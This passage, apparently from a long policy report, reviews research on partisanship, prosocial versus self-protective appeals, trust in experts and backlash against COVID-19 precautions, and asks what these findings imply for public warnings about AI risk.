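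Information moved the parties together only about half the time, and otherwise moved nobody. Reminding parents of a likely winter surge made them 16 points more likely to plan a booster for a vaccinated child, the largest effect, but had no clear effect on plans for unvaccinated children. The experiments measured only stated intentions and opinions, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. In two of the five information experiments, they could not rule out a party difference of 10 points.

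### Is AI risk partisan?

Concern about AI was hardly partisan among American voters in 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In earlier Pew surveys, Republicans had been the more worried party. In a Gallup poll that year, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. By comparison with that 9-point gap, the partisan gap in mask-wearing never fell below 14 points in Gallup's pandemic panel. These polls predate the warnings of September 2026, so they cannot show whether the warnings divided the parties.

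Trump's statements that month could divide Republicans. According to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But within three weeks he had signed the accord with AI companies and put an official in charge of the subject. Republicans who look to him for a view could follow either his statement or his actions.

Republican politicians also disagree with one another about AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, has pressed for state rules on AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and Steve Bannon signed the call to ban superintelligence. After the spring of 2020, few Republicans of similar standing argued for stricter COVID-19 rules.

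Some people are trying to turn AI risk into a party matter. Two days after Coxon's resignation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described an effort, "apparently on the right", to discredit him. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus reports a thread that cast Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence, and false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, so he had no obvious reason to protect him, but he did not count how many people were spreading the claims. A reader who accepts either this story or Bauer's theory about Democrats and the midterms can dismiss Coxon's warning without considering whether it is true.

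On this evidence, AI risk is not yet partisan among voters, but national politics is making it more so, with the Republican White House resisting limits on AI and Democrats more favourable to them. Wei Dai's prediction that AI risk would become politicised looks sound, though early. The parties could still switch sides under a Democratic president, as their views of Ebola suggest.

Canes-Wrone and colleagues' comparison of masks and isolation is a reason to expect the partisan division over AI to deepen. An opinion about whether AI will kill everyone requires no sacrifice and is easy to display, so in those respects it is more like wearing a mask than staying at home. A pause would burden most voters little at first, which might slow the division but also leaves them free to treat the pause as a question of party loyalty.

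The UCLA experiments tested vaccines and masks, so they can only suggest, not show, that people who warn about AI should be wary of celebrating when a famous politician supports them. Trump's endorsement in October 2020 made some strong Republicans more willing to be vaccinated but reduced willingness among Americans overall. Guidance from a nonpartisan official body would be safer, but no American AI agency is as well known as the CDC was, and much of the public warning has come from company executives. Musk is one of the best known of these executives, and his support for slowing down may also act as a party cue because of his ties to Trump.

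## Appeals to protect oneself and appeals to protect others

Someone who avoids crowds in an epidemic is less likely to fall ill and less likely to infect others, so officials can truthfully stress either benefit. A self-protective appeal asks people to protect themselves, and a prosocial appeal asks them to protect others.

People often care about more than their own welfare. In a 2014 experiment, Molly Crockett and colleagues found that participants gave up more money to spare a stranger electric shocks than to spare themselves. If people were mainly selfish, we would expect appeals to protect oneself to work better than appeals to protect others. We would also expect free riding, because a selfish person who learns that other people's vaccinations will shield her has less reason to get her own.

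The better appeal probably depends on the audience. Suppose a 25-year-old student, if infected, has a 10% chance of passing the virus to her 85-year-old grandmother. At the death rates that Levin and colleagues estimated for those ages, the student's infection has a 1.5% chance of killing her grandmother, which is 150 times the chance that it kills the student. Even if she cares only a tenth as much about her grandmother's life as about her own, protecting her grandmother is the stronger reason to stay at home. The grandmother's strongest reason to stay at home is the risk to her own life.

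### An advantage that lasted a few weeks

*Don't get it or don't spread it* (Jordan, Yoeli and Rand, 2021) reports the best-known comparison of the two appeals. On 14 and 16 March 2020, when the United States had fewer than 2,000 confirmed cases, the researchers recruited 2,176 people for two experiments through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read that the virus was "a serious threat to you", to "your community", or to both, and looked at a matching flier. They then rated from 0 to 100 how firmly they intended to take precautions such as washing their hands more and staying at home. The first experiment also included a group that saw no message.

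Between 17 and 30 April the researchers repeated the comparison with 3,985 people. This time they asked about intentions both before and after the message, and about a different list of precautions, including masks.

| Message | First March experiment | April, before the message | April, after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.4 | not tested | not tested |
| threat to you | 79.2 | 70.9 | 74.5 |
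| threat to your community | 81.9 | 73.5 | 76.7 |
| threat to both | 79.8 | 72.1 | 75.1 |

In March, only the community message did clearly better than no message (*d* = 0.33). Across both March experiments, it also did better than the self-protective message, by about 2.5 points (*d* = 0.16). In April, scores rose by 3 to 4 points after all three messages, with no meaningful difference between them. Every April participant read a message, so some of that rise may come from asking people the same questions twice.

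Jordan and colleagues don't know why the difference disappeared. A plausible reason is that people had already heard the argument. If a quarter of participants in mid-March had not considered that they might infect others, and reading this raised their intentions by 10 points, the average would rise by 2.5 points. If only 5% had still not considered it a month later, the average would rise by 0.5 points, too little for even the April experiments to detect reliably. In a survey of North American and European adults cited in *Testing persuasive messaging to encourage COVID-19 risk reduction*, more than 80% said they kept their distance to protect both themselves and others. But the April messages and precautions also differed from those in March, so this explanation is only a guess.

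Other researchers got mixed results. In *Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging Can Equally Promote COVID-19 Prevention Intention*, Miyajima and Murakami (2021) found no difference between the two appeals in Japan. In *The effect of messaging and gender on intentions*, Capraro and Barcelo (2020) told 2,459 Americans that the virus threatened "you", "your family", "your community" or "your country". Only "your community" made people more willing to wear a mask than no such message did. Men were less willing than women, but there was almost no gap in counties that required masks. In *Message Framing Effects on Individuals' Social Distancing and Helping Behavior*, Ceylan and Hayran (2021) found that prosocial messages worked better mainly among people who were less afraid of the virus, as the example of the student would suggest.

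*The effectiveness of moral messages on public health behavioral intentions* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2020) compared moral arguments for keeping one's distance. Some of its 1,032 American participants read that they should do so because it was their duty to others, because a good person would, or because of the consequences for everyone. Others read a message with no moral argument. The appeal to duty had the largest effects, but they were modest.

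### Vaccines that protect other people

Before COVID-19, researchers had tested whether telling people that a vaccine protects others makes them more willing to get it. In a 2017 study of about 2,100 people in Asian and Western countries, Cornelia Betsch and colleagues found that explaining herd immunity made people more willing to be vaccinated, especially in the Western countries, where willingness was lower to begin with. But in a 2014 American study by Kristin Hendrix and colleagues, parents became more likely to plan to vaccinate their child against measles when they read about the benefit to the child, but not when they read only about the benefit to society.

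Ozan Isler and colleagues measured actual vaccinations rather than plans to get vaccinated. They offered free flu vaccines at a hospital in Istanbul where most patients were at high risk. Among 222 unvaccinated patients, 42% of those who heard about the benefit to themselves accepted, compared with 34% of those who heard about the benefit to others. With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance.

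In early 2021, Daniel Freeman and colleagues at Oxford gave 18,855 British adults different written information about the COVID-19 vaccines. The wording made no difference to most people, who were already fairly willing to be vaccinated. Among the 10% who were strongly hesitant, information about the personal benefits reduced hesitancy more than information about the benefits to everyone, perhaps because people who distrust a vaccine have little reason to think it would help others.

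A prosocial appeal for a vaccine also includes the factual claim that the vaccine stops people from infecting others. Walensky overstated this effect in March 2021, and the Delta and Omicron variants then weakened it. People who had accepted the vaccine mainly to protect relatives had particular reason to feel misled.

### Pressure or choice

Officials can also make a prosocial appeal by shaming people. Oregon ran a campaign with the slogan "Don't accidentally kill someone", whereas New Zealand explained why each precaution worked and what people could do.

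Legate and colleagues (2022) tested two styles of message in *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Between April and September 2020, they recruited 25,718 people in 89 countries. Some read a message that acknowledged how hard distancing was, gave reasons for it and left them some choice in how to do it. Others read a message that told them what they must do and relied on shame. The rest read no message.

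People who read the pressuring message were more likely than those who read nothing to say they kept their distance out of guilt or to avoid disapproval, by about 0.24 standard deviations. They also felt about 0.15 standard deviations more defiant than people who read the choice-supporting message, but no more defiant than people who read nothing. Neither message changed how much people planned to keep their distance over the next week or the next six months, which *The Psychological Science Accelerator’s COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* describes as unexpected.

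Most participants already kept their distance and agreed with the advice, so there was little left for either message to change. Testing one short message also can't show what months of shaming would do.

### From intentions to behaviour

*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* (Pink, Stagnaro and Chu, 2023) gives the clearest evidence that it mattered little which reason a message gave. The researchers collected 56 short messages, 31 from the social science literature and 25 from members of the public, and ran three large experiments on the four that people rated highest. All four raised intentions to take precautions compared with no message, but none consistently raised them more than a plain reminder of the virus and the recommended precautions. An earlier version was titled *Short messages encouraging compliance with COVID-19 public health guidelines have minimal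 persuasive effects*.

Even when a message does change people's intentions, it changes their behaviour less. People want to give a respectable answer, and later they forget or accept a friend's dinner invitation. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in 2006 and found that interventions which changed intentions by *d* = 0.66 on average changed behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. By that ratio, the March advantage of 0.16 for Jordan and colleagues' community message would be about 0.09 for behaviour. Researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, and they would have to observe what those people did.

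The few studies that measured behaviour had mixed results. Adam Grant and David Hofmann put signs beside soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital in 2011. Staff cleaned their hands more when a sign mentioned protecting patients, but not when it mentioned protecting themselves. On Facebook, Sachin Banker and Joowon Park found that fewer people clicked through to the CDC's advice from "protect your community" than from "protect yourself", while "protect your loved ones" got about as many clicks as the latter. In Denmark, text messages about the threat to "you" or "your family" made people intend to stay at home more, but didn't clearly change what they later reported doing, though many participants had dropped out by then.

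Jordan and colleagues ran a field test in December 2020 in a newsletter with 152,556 subscribers. The newsletter invited readers to get an app that would warn them if they had been near an infected person. Among those who opened the email, 6.3% clicked the link when the text mentioned the benefit to themselves, 6.6% when it mentioned the benefit to others and 7.3% when it mentioned both. The publisher assigned the versions by surname and sent them on different days, so something other than the wording may explain the gap of one percentage point between the first and last versions. Readers who clicked also may not have installed the app.

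In other fields, too, the evidence on whether moral appeals change behaviour is mixed, according to *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis that combines the results of many studies.

Reminders that made the next step easy had larger effects. In a trial with 93,354 people, Hengchen Dai and colleagues texted patients of a Los Angeles health system who had just become eligible for a COVID-19 vaccine. The reminder raised the share who got vaccinated by 3.6 percentage points. Adding a video meant to persuade them did not raise that share further.

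### What an AI warning could ask for

A person could take each precaution in these experiments alone, and it helped at least a little even if nobody else took it. Individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from an AI catastrophe. Self-protective advice about AI exists only for smaller harms such as job losses, for which Shumer suggests practising with a good model and building up savings.

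The most that ordinary people can do to prevent extinction is political, such as writing to a legislator. Suppose, generously, that one letter lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. That reduces the writer's own risk of death by about as much as avoiding a 130-metre drive on an American road, but it saves eight lives on average among the other 8 billion people. A purely selfish person would have little reason to write, so a warning about extinction has to appeal to concern for others to give people a good reason to act. People also join campaigns out of anger or because their friends do, so appeals to self-interest can work better than this calculation suggests.

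"Don't spread it" does have a close counterpart for people who build AI, because an engineer who works on a dangerous system puts others at risk, much as an infected person does, and can stop doing so. Public health experiments offer little guidance on how to address the staff of AI companies, because they are few and well informed, and most have heard the argument many times.

### Tests of AI messages in 2025 and 2026

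No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to AI warnings that differ only in whether they mention the reader, the reader's family or humanity. The nearest test is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

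Personal and family appeals seem to have done better than humanity-wide ones, but the themes also differ in the kind of harm and in how likely that harm seems. Respondents had to choose among six themes, so one would have come last even if all six had moved them. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that jobs and children have the most potential to mobilise people, but they measured only which messages people found compelling. Their focus groups also weaken the case for jobs. Participants cared a great deal about their work, but they rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

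Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, advise campaigning on everyday harms in the hope that the resulting laws, such as required testing and outside audits, will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign could get no further than parental controls for chatbots. They have published this plan, but a parent who joins a campaign about chatbots may not have read it.

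The research firm Engagious also put everyday harms first in scripts it tested on focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who gave their reactions as they listened. In July 2026 the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard and which horrified many. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that talk of catastrophe then no longer seemed like fearmongering. The firm also changed other parts of the script, did not assign people to versions at random, and doesn't say how many took part.

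Participants in the July groups didn't think AI was making them dumber, so they rejected the claim that it makes people dumber, but they worried about what it does to children. They also supported six proposed rules, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners may not need to convince people of the risk of extinction to win support for rules such as incident reporting.

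Warnings about AI catastrophe don't seem to crowd out concern about present harms, a worry Marcetic raised in Jacobin. In 2025, the University of Zurich described three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and disinformation.

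Family appeals have been tested more strictly on climate change, another shared harm that one person can hardly affect. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 people read either a factual climate report or a letter written by AI as if from a child or another person living in the future. Neither letter clearly raised support for climate policies or willingness to donate compared with the report, and the child's letter did no better than the other.

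Stated support for a cause is also a poor guide to what people will do for it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk to people about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. These conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a chat about something unrelated. But across 15 combinations of chatbot and conversation style, the combinations that most increased support for a petition did not win the most signatures. Neither Engagious nor Trippenbach and colleagues asked participants to sign anything.

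## How far trust in experts fell, and what caused it

In polls, Americans' trust in experts fell unevenly, though people on both sides of the arguments over masks and closures often say the pandemic destroyed it. Confidence in scientists fell by about ten percentage points from a high level. Opinion of the CDC fell much further, in two drops, the second after the pandemic was over.

### Confidence in scientists

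Since 2016 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans how much confidence they have in various groups to act "in the best interests of the public". They can answer a great deal, a fair amount, not too much or none at all. The table uses the results for each wave from Pew Research Center (2026). The last three columns add "a great deal" and "a fair amount" together, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

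| Survey | Great deal of confidence in scientists | At least a fair amount, scientists | At least a fair amount, business leaders | At least a fair amount, elected officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 21% | 76% | 41% | 27% |
| January 2019 | 35% | 86% | 46% | 36% |
| April 2020 | 39% | 87% | 48% | 36% |
| December 2021 | 29% | 78% | 40% | 24% |
| September–October 2023 | 23% | 73% | 35% | 25% |
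| October 2025 | 28% | 77% | 36% | 28% |

The size of the fall depends on the starting date. Confidence in scientists was ten points lower in October 2025 than in April 2020, but about the same as in 2016. Medical scientists did slightly worse. Confidence in them rose from 84% in 2016 to 89% in April 2020, then fell to 79% in October 2025.

Strong trust fell more than moderate trust. Roy Perlis and colleagues reported in 2024 that the share of American adults with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals dropped from about 72% in April 2020 to 40% in January 2024. Yet in July 2026, 86% told the health research organisation KFF (2026) that they had at least a fair amount of trust in their own doctor. Many people seem to have moved from strong to moderate trust, and people may also like their own doctor better than the profession.

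### Two falls for the CDC

The share of Americans who told Gallup that the CDC was doing an excellent or good job, rather than an only fair or poor one, fell from 64% in April 2019 to 40% in September 2021 (Gallup, 2024). Gallup didn't ask the question between those dates, so its polls can't show which events caused the drop. The share stayed at 40% or 41% until 2024, then fell nine points in the next year (Gallup, *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen*, 2025). It reached a record low of 26% in September 2026 (Adkins, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, 2026). More than a third of the fall since 2019 therefore happened after 2024, and early messages about masks are unlikely to have caused that part.

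Other pollsters get much higher numbers for the CDC than Gallup does. The de Beaumont Foundation's *Trust in CDC falls* (2026) describes polls in which about 75% of Americans trusted the agency's health recommendations from 2022 to 2025, while Gallup's rating was about 40%. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (2026) found that 47% viewed the CDC favourably, within weeks of Gallup's 26%. Someone who thinks the CDC does an "only fair" job may still follow its advice.

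Changes in question wording can also exaggerate a trend. KFF's president said that 85% of Americans trusted the CDC six years ago and fewer than half now trust it on vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*. But the 2020 question was about the new coronavirus and the later ones were about vaccines, so some people who trusted the CDC in 2020 might not have trusted it on vaccines even then.

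Trust fell first among Republicans, then among Democrats after Donald Trump returned to office and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, his health secretary. KFF found that the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC on vaccines fell from 88% in September 2023 to 55% in January 2026. That month the government cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination. Among people who had heard about the change, 53% said it made them trust the health agencies less and 14% said more, although Kennedy had predicted that it would "rebuild trust in public health".

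### Outside the United States

In 2025, Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues published one of the largest international surveys of trust in scientists, covering nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023. The average trust score was 3.6 out of 5, with the United States in the top third, according to *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026). This is good evidence against a worldwide collapse in trust, but a single survey can't show whether trust had fallen since 2019.

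In Britain, 63% of people trusted science "a lot" in 2020, compared with 34% in a survey published in April 2026, though 84% still had at least some trust. Strong trust seems to have started falling early. *Public views of coronavirus science and scientists* (Gooberman-Hill, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a YouGov survey of 2,025 adults in England from November 2020. About 37% said they had trusted the available scientific information on the coronavirus a lot in March, and 25% said they did at the time of the survey. Some may have misremembered how they felt in March, but those who had lost trust did so before any vaccine was available.

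### Telling the explanations apart

At least six explanations for the fall are in circulation, and each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Officials managed their messages | trust drops when this comes out, mostly among people who hear about it |
| Officials reversed their advice | trust drops after each reversal, even an honest one |
| Party politics | the parties move apart, or swap places when the government changes |
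| Hardship during the pandemic | trust drops most among people who suffered most |
| Return from an unusual peak | trust falls to its earlier level and stops |
| Wider loss of trust in institutions | groups that had little to do with the pandemic lose as much |

A wider loss of trust explains much of the drop in confidence in scientists. Between April 2020 and autumn 2023, it fell by 14 points in Pew Research Center surveys, compared with an average of about 11 points for the other seven groups in Pew's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, which include police officers, religious leaders and the military. Confidence in school principals fell by 17 points.

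In its first fall, between 2019 and 2021, the CDC's rating dropped 24 points, while the 12 other agencies Gallup rated in both years lost about 9 on average. The Food and Drug Administration, which authorised the vaccines, lost only 4. So most of the CDC's loss came from something specific to the CDC or its part in the pandemic. But the CDC gave the advice on masks, reversed that advice, overstated what vaccines did and was associated with restrictions people resented, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these mattered most.

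A return to normal is a reasonable explanation for the Pew figures, although confidence in scientists was already 86% in January 2019, a year before the virus appeared, so the outbreak did not create the peak. The explanation fails for the CDC, whose rating in Gallup's polls never fell below 50% before the pandemic. The rating fell to 50% in November 2014, during the Ebola scare, but was back at 66% by December 2017. It did not recover in a similar way between 2021 and 2024.

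Party best predicts who lost confidence in scientists. The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in them fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has changed little since. Among Democrats, the share was 91% in 2020 and 90% in 2025. Both parties lived through the same reversals on masks and vaccines, so the reversals alone can't have caused the Republican decline. They could still have contributed if Republicans heard about officials' mistakes more often or were more ready to see them as lies.

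James Druckman, a political scientist quoted by Pearson, attributes part of the party gap to people changing parties. Over several decades, religious people, who tend to trust science less, moved towards the Republicans, and graduates moved towards the Democrats. This can widen the gap without anyone changing their mind about science. But party switching can't explain the fall in the national average, or a drop as fast as 22 points in 20 months.

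The evidence that hardship reduced trust is weak. In the English survey, people who had tested positive or thought they had been infected reported the largest fall in strong trust, about 15 points, compared with 12 overall. They were also more likely to say they had distrusted the information from the start. People who doubt the advice may take more risks and catch the virus, which would produce the same pattern.

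The polls only hint at whether managed messages lowered trust. In the 68-country survey, people rated scientists lower on openness than on other aspects of trustworthiness. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks scientists lost some trust because they failed to say that their conclusions might change. Polls taken a year apart are too infrequent to show the effect of a particular episode, such as Fauci's admission about herd immunity. A better study would question the same people every month and compare those who heard about the episode with similar people who did not.

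### Whether trust changes what people do

The practical argument for preserving trust is that distrustful people won't take precautions. Surveys in many countries have found that people who trust scientists are more willing to keep their distance and get vaccinated. Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, set out to confirm that trust causes this willingness and found no sign that it does. They began with a survey of 326 unvaccinated Germans in March 2021. The correlation between trust in scientists and the intention to get vaccinated was 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

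In May they ran an experiment with 1,707 unvaccinated adults. Each participant read ten real statements that well-known scientists had made about COVID-19, on topics such as symptoms and future waves, and learned after each one whether it had proved correct. One group read eight statements that had proved correct, and the other read only two. None of the statements were about masks, vaccines or other precautions.

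As intended, the first group ended up clearly more trusting than the second (*d* = 0.49). But it was no more willing to keep its distance or wash its hands, and slightly less willing to wear masks (*d* = 0.11) or get vaccinated (*d* = 0.17). Wingen and colleagues suspected that learning how often scientists had been wrong might have frightened the second group into taking more care. They measured fear in a further experiment that summer and found no difference between the groups. The first group's lower willingness did not reappear in that experiment, or in a third one in January 2022 about an imaginary future pandemic.

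The most useful test combines the three experiments, which included 3,761 people. The correct statements raised trust by about 0.60 standard deviations. Trust and vaccination intentions have a correlation of about 0.6, so if that correlation were entirely causal, intentions should have risen by about 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36. The estimated change was −0.06, and the data are compatible with a rise of at most 0.07. A third factor, such as political outlook or upbringing, may make people both trust scientists and want the vaccine.

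An American poll had a similar result. In January 2026, 81% of adults told KFF they were confident that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe for children, while 47% trusted the CDC to provide reliable vaccine information. So at least a third of adults were confident in the vaccine's safety without trusting the agency's information. Their confidence may have come from their doctors or from their own experience with a familiar vaccine.

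This weakens one argument against strategic messaging, that people will comply less in future if officials mislead them. If trust can fall by half a standard deviation without changing what people intend to do, the loss of compliance may be small. But the German participants learned that scientists had made wrong predictions, whereas critics of Fauci and the CDC complain about deception, and people may forgive a bad forecast more easily than a lie. The experiments also changed trust for only a few minutes, and Wingen and colleagues accept that lasting trust, built up over years, might still affect behaviour. They tested only one country and measured only intentions. Officials also have reasons to be honest that don't depend on compliance.

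### Where AI warnings start from

The public trusts some of the people warning about AI much more than others. In April 2020, 89% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in medical scientists. In October 2025, 77% had that much confidence in scientists and 36% in business leaders. If Americans see Hinton and Bengio as scientists and Amodei and Altman as business leaders, both pairs start with less trust than health officials' scientific advisers did, the professors by 12 points and the executives by 53.

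These groups are only stand-ins, but surveys about AI itself found similar distrust. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Dror Walter and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they feared unintended consequences, though views of AI scientists were less divided by party. All these surveys were done before the warnings of September 2026.

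The public may distinguish a company's researchers from its executives, as it does for health agencies. In February 2026 Americans had more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in their leaders, according to SSRS's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders* (2026). By analogy, Coxon might be more believable than Amodei, though AI company researchers, unlike health agency staff, can hold shares in their employer.

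The German experiments are an uncertain guide to how much trust will matter for AI. By 2021 most people had already made up their minds about masks and vaccines, so their trust in experts could no longer change their views much. Few people have settled views about a law on testing AI models, and most can't judge the danger from their own experience, so their views may depend more on whom they believe.

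Distrust also works differently with AI. People who distrusted the CDC in 2020 had a reason to doubt that the virus was as dangerous as the agency said, while people who think AI companies are reckless have a reason to believe that their products are dangerous, even when the companies give the warning. But they have less reason to accept the remedies those companies propose, such as Amodei's plan for the industry to agree on its own limits.

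## Backlash against precautions judged excessive afterwards

Much of the anger at health officials is about what they made people do rather than what they told them. Parents remember school closures and want to know whether they were worth it. That depends on what would have happened if the schools had stayed open, which nobody observed.

Suppose 100 countries separately face the same danger, which has a 10% chance of causing each a loss of 100, and all of them take a precaution that costs 3 and halves that chance. The precaution saves each country 5 on average, so it is worth taking.

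| Number of countries | What the precaution did | What people there see |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | nothing, because no disaster was coming | the cost and no disaster |
| 5 | prevented a disaster | the cost and no disaster |
| 5 | failed to prevent a disaster | the cost and the disaster |

Suppose 100 countries take the same precaution against a possible disaster. In 95 of them, people see the cost and no disaster. The precaution prevented a disaster in only 5 of those 95, and nobody can tell which 5. In the other 5 countries the disaster happens anyway, so the precaution looks useless. Taking it was the right decision in all 100 countries, but none of them has visible proof of that.

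The lack of a disaster is very weak evidence that the danger was imaginary. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the danger was real should lower her estimate only to about 49% if a real danger would still have left her country unharmed 95% of the time. People usually lower their estimates much more.

### Swine flu, the year 2000 and swine flu again

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected up to 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people got the vaccine that autumn, but the virus never spread beyond the base. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials stopped the programme in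 December.

Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024), in *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, treat the 1976 decision to vaccinate Americans against swine flu as a forerunner of lockdowns, rushed and based on little evidence. They rely on a 1978 review for the American government by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg. One of the review's most useful criticisms was that officials had decided in a single step to make the vaccine and give it to everyone, when they could have made it, stored it and waited for a second outbreak. Russell Alexander, a public health professor advising the government, had asked what new evidence would make his colleagues switch from vaccinating to stockpiling, but they did not pursue the question.

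Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. American companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little broke. Critics pointed out that Italy and South Korea had done much less and also had little trouble. Defenders of the spending answered that software makers had fixed their products for customers everywhere, and that countries starting late could copy the repairs that mattered. The comparison is good evidence that the last few billion dollars bought little, but it doesn't show that the first few billion were also spent to little effect.

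In June 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of another swine flu, and governments bought vaccines in bulk. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. A year later the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and national governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. It also objected that the WHO had kept its expert advisers' names secret, so outsiders could not check their ties to drug companies. Fineberg then chaired a review for the WHO that agreed the secrecy was a mistake but found no evidence that commercial interests had driven the decisions.

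Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 H1N1 virus, but in 2012 Fatimah Dawood of the CDC and her colleagues estimated that it had killed about 284,000 people, most of them under 65. By then the pandemic was already seen as a false alarm. After its health minister was ridiculed for overbuying, the French state let its stock of well over a billion masks shrink to about 150 million by early 2020. A change in who was supposed to buy masks also contributed to the decline.

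### School closures

Critics and defenders of the COVID-19 precautions often measure different things. The Royal Society's *Packages of non-pharmaceutical interventions with complementary effects unequivocally reduced COVID-19 infections* (2023) summarises six reviews by the society, Britain's national academy of science. The reviews looked mainly at infections and found positive but limited evidence for most single precautions, and a clear effect only for combinations. Herby and colleagues count only deaths, partly because countries tested for infection so differently. A precaution can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so it makes sense to judge precautions separately.

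School closures are the hardest precaution to defend. British ministers decided to close schools on 18 March 2020, in relative haste and with limited evidence that this would slow infections, according to CRAE's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a children's rights briefing. The Guardian reported from the Inquiry's hearings that the education department had made no contingency plans for closures. Michael Gove, a cabinet minister at the time, admitted that the government "did not pay enough attention to the impact particularly on children".

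In 2023 Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 countries and estimated that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal year's learning, with poorer children losing more. School closures may not explain the whole loss. Sweden kept schools open for children under 16, yet its 15-year-olds' maths scores in the international PISA tests fell by about 20 points between 2018 and 2022, compared with an average fall of about 15 in rich countries.

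The Royal Society found fewer infections where schools closed, though the effect varied with pupils' age and how well people kept to the rules. In March 2020 nobody knew how much children spread the virus, so closing schools for a few weeks was defensible. Keeping them closed into the following year, as many American districts did, was much harder to defend after the European reopenings that Macedo and Lee describe.

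### Whether Britain locked down too late

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its second report, on political decisions. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, summed up Britain's response to the pandemic as "too little, too late". According to the inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), a mandatory lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48%. But Hallett also thought that earlier, milder restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or even made it unnecessary.

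The economist David Paton wrote in UnHerd (2025) that the claim that locking down a week earlier would have saved almost half the lives was "simply not credible". He cited Herby and colleagues' estimate that lockdowns cut COVID-19 deaths by about 3%, and the statistician Simon Wood's finding that infections in England were already falling before each national lockdown.

Three months later the Office for Statistics Regulation's letter to the Inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected to the claim that modelling had "established" the 48% figure. The regulator had also checked with Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College modeller who gave the Inquiry the estimate. The model had moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the compulsory lockdown a week earlier. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was "too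 definitive". He kept the finding that Britain had locked down too late and promised stronger checks on future summaries.

Ferguson's clarification weakens both the Inquiry's headline and Paton's objection to it. Herby and colleagues compared strict lockdowns with a policy of recommendations alone. The modellers moved the recommendations earlier too, so their 48% estimate includes the effect of everything people did voluntarily after 16 March. Both figures could be roughly right if most of the benefit came from people changing their behaviour early. Herby and colleagues note in a footnote that if infections double every week, acting a week sooner can more than halve deaths. But they doubt that timing mattered so much in practice, because places where the virus arrived early did badly regardless of when they locked down.

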